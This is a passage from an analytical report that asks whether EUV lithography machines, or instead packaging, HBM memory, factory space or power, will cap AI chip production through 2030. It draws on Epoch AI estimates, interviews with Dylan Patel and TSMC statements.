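A high-NA machine is slower than a standard one but prints finer patterns, so it can replace several exposures with one. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports that the EXE:5200B, a high-NA machine, processes 175 wafers an hour and that Intel found it could reduce three exposures to one. At the rated speeds, one high-NA machine does the work of about 2.3 standard machines on layers that would otherwise need three exposures, 1.5 on layers that would need two, and three-quarters of a machine on layers that need only one.

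Rubin gains little from high-NA because N3E and its successors print each EUV layer in a single exposure. High-NA would help on later processes, where each wafer would otherwise need more passes through an EUV machine.

Intel already uses high-NA machines in high-volume production for some layers of its 18A process, as ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced. Samsung plans to start in 2028, and TSMC not until about 2030. By December 2025, all high-NA machines together had exposed only 500,000 wafers, fewer than Patel assumes one standard machine exposes in a year.

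### Older factories

If EUV machines run short, chipmakers could make AI chips without them. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the March 2026 interview, suggested going back to 7-nanometre processes, which can use DUV machines and multiple exposures, as Chinese factories do now.

The argument starts from two Nvidia GPUs. The A100, made on a 7-nanometre process, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the much newer B100 performs about three times as many, a little over 1,000 trillion. Part of that gain comes from better design, which engineers could copy in a new 7-nanometre chip. If the world can make as many 7-nanometre wafers as 3-nanometre ones, and each 7-nanometre wafer is worth half as much, the old factories might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

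Dylan Patel replied that operations per second are a poor measure, because large AI models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread one model over 160 GPUs. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between nearby chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. An older process fits less computing on each chip, so more of the data has to move over the slower connections. As evidence, Patel compared Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs running DeepSeek's model and Kimi K2.5. At 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times better than Hopper, though its raw speed is only two or three times higher.

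That comparison shows how much communication matters, but it is weak evidence against older factories. TSMC makes both Hopper and Blackwell on the N5 family, so the gap comes from design and networking rather than smaller transistors. A new 7-nanometre chip could copy some of those improvements. Patel accepts this and agrees that chipmakers could put several 7-nanometre dies in one package, as Huawei has done, but points out that they can do the same with 3-nanometre dies. Older factories could still help in a shortage, because their chips would be made in addition to the newer ones.

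Buyers accept older chips when computing is scarce. Patel has seen AI labs agree to pay up to $2.40 an hour for Hopper GPUs that were about two years old and cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run.

A stronger objection is that there aren't enough 7-nanometre wafers. Dwarkesh Patel's rough figure for the world was 150,000 a month, or 1.8 million a year. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 N3 wafers, and replacing them would take 110,000 7-nanometre wafers if each has half the value of an N3 wafer. Even if every current customer gave up their 7-nanometre wafers, the world's supply would replace only about 16 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year.

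These chips would still need HBM, whose DRAM wafers use EUV. If they need as much memory as the Rubin chips they replace, the memory for 16 gigawatts of them would take about 13 million EUV passes, enough to make 6 or 7 gigawatts of Rubin chips. The net gain would be about 10 gigawatts a year, or 5% of Dylan Patel's ceiling. Chipmakers could build more 7-nanometre lines, but the chips would use more electricity for the same computing. Patel thinks this could happen if demand is extreme enough, though it is unlikely.

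### More exposures or fewer EUV layers

Chipmakers could also keep the newer processes and print some of the EUV layers with DUV. The finest metal lines on N5 repeat every 28 nanometres, but a single DUV exposure can print lines that repeat about every 76 nanometres at best, so the finest layers would need about three exposures each. If all 20 EUV layers on an N3 wafer needed three exposures, the DUV passes would rise from about 50 to 110. The extra passes would add cost and risk of errors, so replacing a few of the coarser EUV layers is more plausible than replacing them all.

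Memory makers might find this easier, since they have fewer EUV layers to replace. But on the July call Fouquet said they were still moving from DUV to EUV to save money. A severe shortage of EUV machines could reverse that shift.

A process can also be redesigned to need less EUV. TSMC did this with N3E, but Patel's figure of 20 passes already includes that saving. If TSMC could make the same chips with 15 passes, a gigawatt would take about 1.7 million passes instead of 2 million, and Patel's ceiling would rise to about 230 gigawatts a year. If the redesign's looser dimensions made the chips larger, each wafer would hold fewer of them, which would offset some of the gain.

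Going back to N5 wouldn't reduce EUV passes, even though N5 uses 14 EUV layers per wafer and N3E uses 19. N5 is less dense, so matching one N3E wafer takes about 1.6 N5 wafers, which need about 22 passes.

China is developing its own EUV machines. Patel expects it to have some working by 2030 but not to be making many. ASML took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production, so Chinese machines probably won't raise the ceiling much this decade.

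## Testing whether EUV is the tightest constraint: packaging, memory, factory space and power

To judge which input limits AI chip output in a given year, it helps to know how much of each input's supply AI already uses, how much AI companies could take from other buyers, and how long new supply takes to build. An input is most likely to limit output when AI already uses nearly all of it and new supply would take years to build.

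Some inputs take much longer to expand than others. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre takes one to two years to build, a very large power plant two to three, and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five, including permits. Re-equipping an existing factory takes about two years, partly because customers wait 12 to 18 months for the equipment, much of which comes from ASML. Packaging is quicker to expand. Lead times for packaging equipment were at least seven to nine months in July 2026, according to Monica Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

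### What AI used in 2025

Epoch AI estimates AI's share of the world's logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM from the accelerators that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold. It uses die sizes, yields and memory per chip to calculate how much of each went into them, then divides by world supply. Chipmakers use the components eight to ten weeks before a sale, so Epoch AI shifts its figures back by the same amount. It also adds chips that companies had made but not sold, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s stranded by US export restrictions in 2025.

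Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs 10,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. For example, TSMC's share of the world's most advanced logic capacity varies from 85% to 95%. In the median results for 2025, the four companies used about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of 3- to 5-nanometre logic wafers. In about 5% of the simulations they used more HBM than the world produced, so the top of the 90% range for HBM is about 100%.

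Epoch AI's estimates have gaps, partly because companies don't report sales by chip. The estimates probably understate Google's and Amazon's use, because Epoch AI has no inventory figures for them, and they leave out other designers, such as Meta and Huawei. But Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's share of HBM, 69%, is close to TrendForce's 68%.

A shorter page from Epoch AI gives AI's share as about 12% for logic and over 90% for both CoWoS and HBM. Its logic figure is higher than the longer page's 10% mainly because of timing. The shorter page assumes that TSMC makes the logic wafers 16 weeks before a sale, so it compares AI's use with production from about September 2024 to August 2025, which was 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The quarterly estimates for calendar 2025 add up to 3.8 million, and 10% of that is 11 or 12% of the smaller total. The shorter page also assumes that half of the unfinished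 chips had reached packaging, while the longer one assumes 70% for Nvidia.

During 2025, the four companies' share of CoWoS fell from 99% in the first quarter to 84% in the last, as TSMC's capacity grew from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000. Their share of HBM rose from about 85% to 97%, partly because Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 for the older H100.

Epoch AI warns that the first-quarter CoWoS figure and the last-quarter HBM figure are especially sensitive to its assumptions. For instance, it counts the unfinished chips that Nvidia held on 26 January 2026 as using memory in 2025, though some used it in January, so the rise in HBM's share may be smaller than it looks.

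AI's share of an input is also an unreliable sign of a bottleneck. AI chips are almost the only products that use CoWoS and HBM, so AI's share would be high even if both were plentiful. A lower share doesn't prove there is spare supply, either. In late 2024 the four companies used less than two-thirds of the world's HBM, but Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling much of the rest before US export controls took effect.

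SK Hynix and Micron sold out of HBM for 2025, and TSMC said repeatedly that CoWoS was sold out into 2026. This is stronger evidence than the shares, and together they make a good case that packaging and then memory limited AI chips in those years. EUV machines probably didn't, since about 90% of leading-edge logic wafers went to other products, whose buyers AI companies could outbid.

### Logic wafers and factory space

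AI companies have much less room to outbid others for N3 wafers. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 wafers that year and 86% in 2027.

These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's 10%. Epoch AI counts N3 and N5 together, and most AI chips in 2025 were still on N5. N3 made up about 37% of TSMC's combined N3 and N5 wafers that year, so at that mix, 60% of N3 would be only 22% of the total. The rest of the difference comes from growth and from the processors and networking chips that work alongside accelerators, which Chiam and colleagues also count.

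If AI has a share s of an input, taking the rest from other buyers would raise AI's supply by (1 − s) ÷ s. The table applies this formula to both sets of estimates.

| Input | AI's share | Most that AI could gain from other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| N3 and N5 wafers, 2025 | 10% | 900% |
| N3 wafers, 2026 | 60% | 67% |
| N3 wafers, 2027 | 86% | 16% |
| CoWoS, 2025 | 87% | 15% |
| HBM, 2025 | 90% | 11% |

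By 2027, N3 looks much like packaging and memory did in 2025. The HBM figure understates the limit, because memory makers can also switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM.

Chiam and colleagues calculate the effect of a smaller transfer. Smartphones were due to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of those, about 109,000, to AI chips would make roughly 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7s. At Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, that many wafers would supply about 2 gigawatts of Rubin chips.

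The GPUs would still need packaging and HBM. By Patel's figures, 2 gigawatts of GPUs would need 340,000 DRAM wafers. The phone chips would have used about as many EUV passes on N3 as the GPUs do, so the transfer would leave EUV use on N3 about the same. But the DRAM wafers would need about 1.6 million EUV passes. To supply those, memory makers would have to make less of something else or use their machines more.

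TSMC can't quickly make more N3 wafers because it lacks cleanroom space. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its N3 lines at over 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some process steps to other factories. The shortage goes back several years. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, while demand for AI chips was taking off. TSMC raised its spending by 37% in 2025, but chief executive C.C. Wei told investors in January 2026 that spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. He expected a significant increase in 2028 and 2029.

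TSMC has since expanded its plans. In July, it said it was adding three N3 factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting N5 equipment to N3 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Conversion avoids the wait for a new building, but it adds no EUV machines, and an N3 wafer needs more EUV passes than an N5 wafer. In October, TSMC announced another N3 factory in Tainan for the first half of 2028 and said it had nearly 25 construction projects under way, as 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*.

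TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it works with equipment suppliers well in advance. TSMC therefore seems to expect enough EUV machines for the factories it has planned. His statement doesn't show whether there would be enough for a faster expansion, or for every other chipmaker's plans.

The clearest sign of an EUV shortage would be finished cleanrooms that lack machines. In March 2026, Patel said chipmakers instead had no space for more machines. That could change around 2028, when many of the new factories open, especially as ASML expects demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028.

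### Packaging

In March, Chiam and colleagues thought CoWoS capacity was still tight but easing. TSMC was planning its packaging capacity around the supply of N3 wafers, since extra packaging is no use without chips to package. Customers could also go to other packaging companies such as Amkor and ASE, or use Intel's rival process, EMIB.

By July, packaging was again a serious constraint. Wei said capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed competition from Intel's EMIB-T because customers who used it could buy more of TSMC's wafers. TSMC would have little reason to welcome a rival's product if it could meet demand itself. Monica Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reports that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all still in short supply in September. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* also points to a shortage.

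Packaging is still unlikely to be the limit for long, because TSMC can expand it quickly. Monica Chen's July report cites market talk of at least 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, about three times the capacity at the end of 2025. The number of packages will grow more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting bigger and fewer will fit on each wafer. TSMC already makes some that are five times the size of the largest field a standard lithography machine can expose, and it is developing ones 14 times that size.

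### Memory

Memory supply is harder to expand, and AI needs a lot of memory. Chiam and colleagues expect HBM to go from using three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM to nearly four times as much with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses.

The 700,000 extra Rubin GPUs in the smartphone example need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, at 288 gigabytes each. The same wafer area could make 600 to 800 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 50 to 67 million iPhones at Patel's figure of 12 gigabytes each.

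Taking memory from consumers therefore helps less than it seems to. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7% of the world's DRAM, or nearly 80% as many bits as all the HBM needed in 2026. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers could make only 20 to 27% of the HBM needed that year. Some of the freed memory would also go to servers as ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's new Vera processor, for example, comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor.

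Memory makers also have less reason to switch to HBM, because prices of ordinary DRAM have risen so much that it can be as profitable. AI companies would probably have to pay more for HBM in 2027 to get memory makers to produce more of it. Memory was still very profitable in July 2026, when Wei joked about envying a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 68%.

In the near term, memory makers, like TSMC, are short of factory space. They built no new factories for three or four years because memory prices were low, and Patel expects no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028.

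After that, memory makers will compete with TSMC for EUV machines. Patel estimates that DRAM takes about 41% of the EUV passes, so about 14 of the 34 machines needed for another 10 gigawatts of chips a year would go to memory makers. Solving the shortage of memory factories would therefore make a shortage of EUV machines more likely.

Using ordinary DRAM instead of HBM in AI chips would give far more memory per wafer, but Patel objects that it is much slower. An HBM4 stack transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM along the same length of chip edge transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less. Much of the chip's computing power would sit idle waiting for data. A more promising change is 3D DRAM, which would stack memory cells vertically and get many more bits from each EUV pass. Patel expects it at the end of this decade or early in the next, so it may come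 too late to affect the 2030 ceiling much.

### Power

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest AI training run possible by 2030, rather than total chip output, and expected power to be the first limit. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations was likely to be feasible. If chip supply were the only limit, its median estimate was 9 × 10²⁹. It expected packaging and HBM to limit chip production more than wafers would.

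The power estimate was deliberately conservative. It was based on US data centre capacity growing from 40 gigawatts to about 90 by 2030, leaving roughly 30 for AI. Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026 alone, so that projection now looks much too low.

Patel argues that companies can get around slow grid connections by generating electricity on site. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but data centres can also use ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fuelled equipment, which have data centre orders for hundreds of gigawatts. These alternatives cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. If the price of electricity doubled, an Nvidia Hopper GPU that costs $1.40 an hour to own and run would cost about $1.50.

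This argument is strong on cost but weaker on speed. Orders don't show how soon deliveries will arrive, and Patel concedes that labour is a huge constraint. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take over 400,000 workers, though Patel expects factories to preassemble more of each data centre.

If power were the tightest input, finished chips would pile up without the electricity to run them. TSMC (2026) reported in January that this wasn't happening. Wei had asked cloud companies about power, and they replied that they had planned for it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Customers have a reason to tell a supplier to make more, and Wei said in July that he didn't fully believe their combined demands. But TSMC also checks the progress of data centres so that its chips don't end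 up in storage. Patel says that Google has had to install Nvidia GPUs in its data centres because it can't get enough of its own TPUs made. Some data centres were running late, though, so power and construction may still be the limit at particular sites.

Power would be a much bigger problem if chip output came near the EUV ceiling. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double their use in 2025. Their average power use in 2030 would then be about 114 gigawatts. At Patel's ceiling, chipmakers would add 200 gigawatts of AI chips every year. That figure covers only the computing equipment, and cooling and other losses would raise it to 240 to 260 gigawatts.

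The IEA figure is average use, while the ceiling is measured at full load. Epoch AI reports that Dominion, the largest electricity provider in Northern Virginia, has said the data centres it serves use 60% of their capacity on average. At that rate, one year's chips at the ceiling would draw about 150 gigawatts on average, more than the IEA expects for all the world's data centres combined. Europe 2031's forecast also implies more electricity use than the IEA's. It works out at about 295 gigawatts of AI chips by the end of 2030, which would draw an average of 177 gigawatts at 60% load, before counting cooling.

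The IEA expects shortages of packaging and memory to hold back growth, along with slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, so its projection isn't an independent estimate of how much power will be available.

If the IEA's projection is right, EUV machines won't be the limit this decade. Doubling electricity use would add about 57 gigawatts of average demand. At 60% load, with 25% extra for cooling and losses, that would power about 76 gigawatts of new chips over five years, or 15 gigawatts a year worldwide. Making those chips would occupy about 53 EUV machines, a fifth of those already installed. But Patel expects the United States alone to add more than 15 gigawatts in 2026, so the IEA's projection may well be too low.
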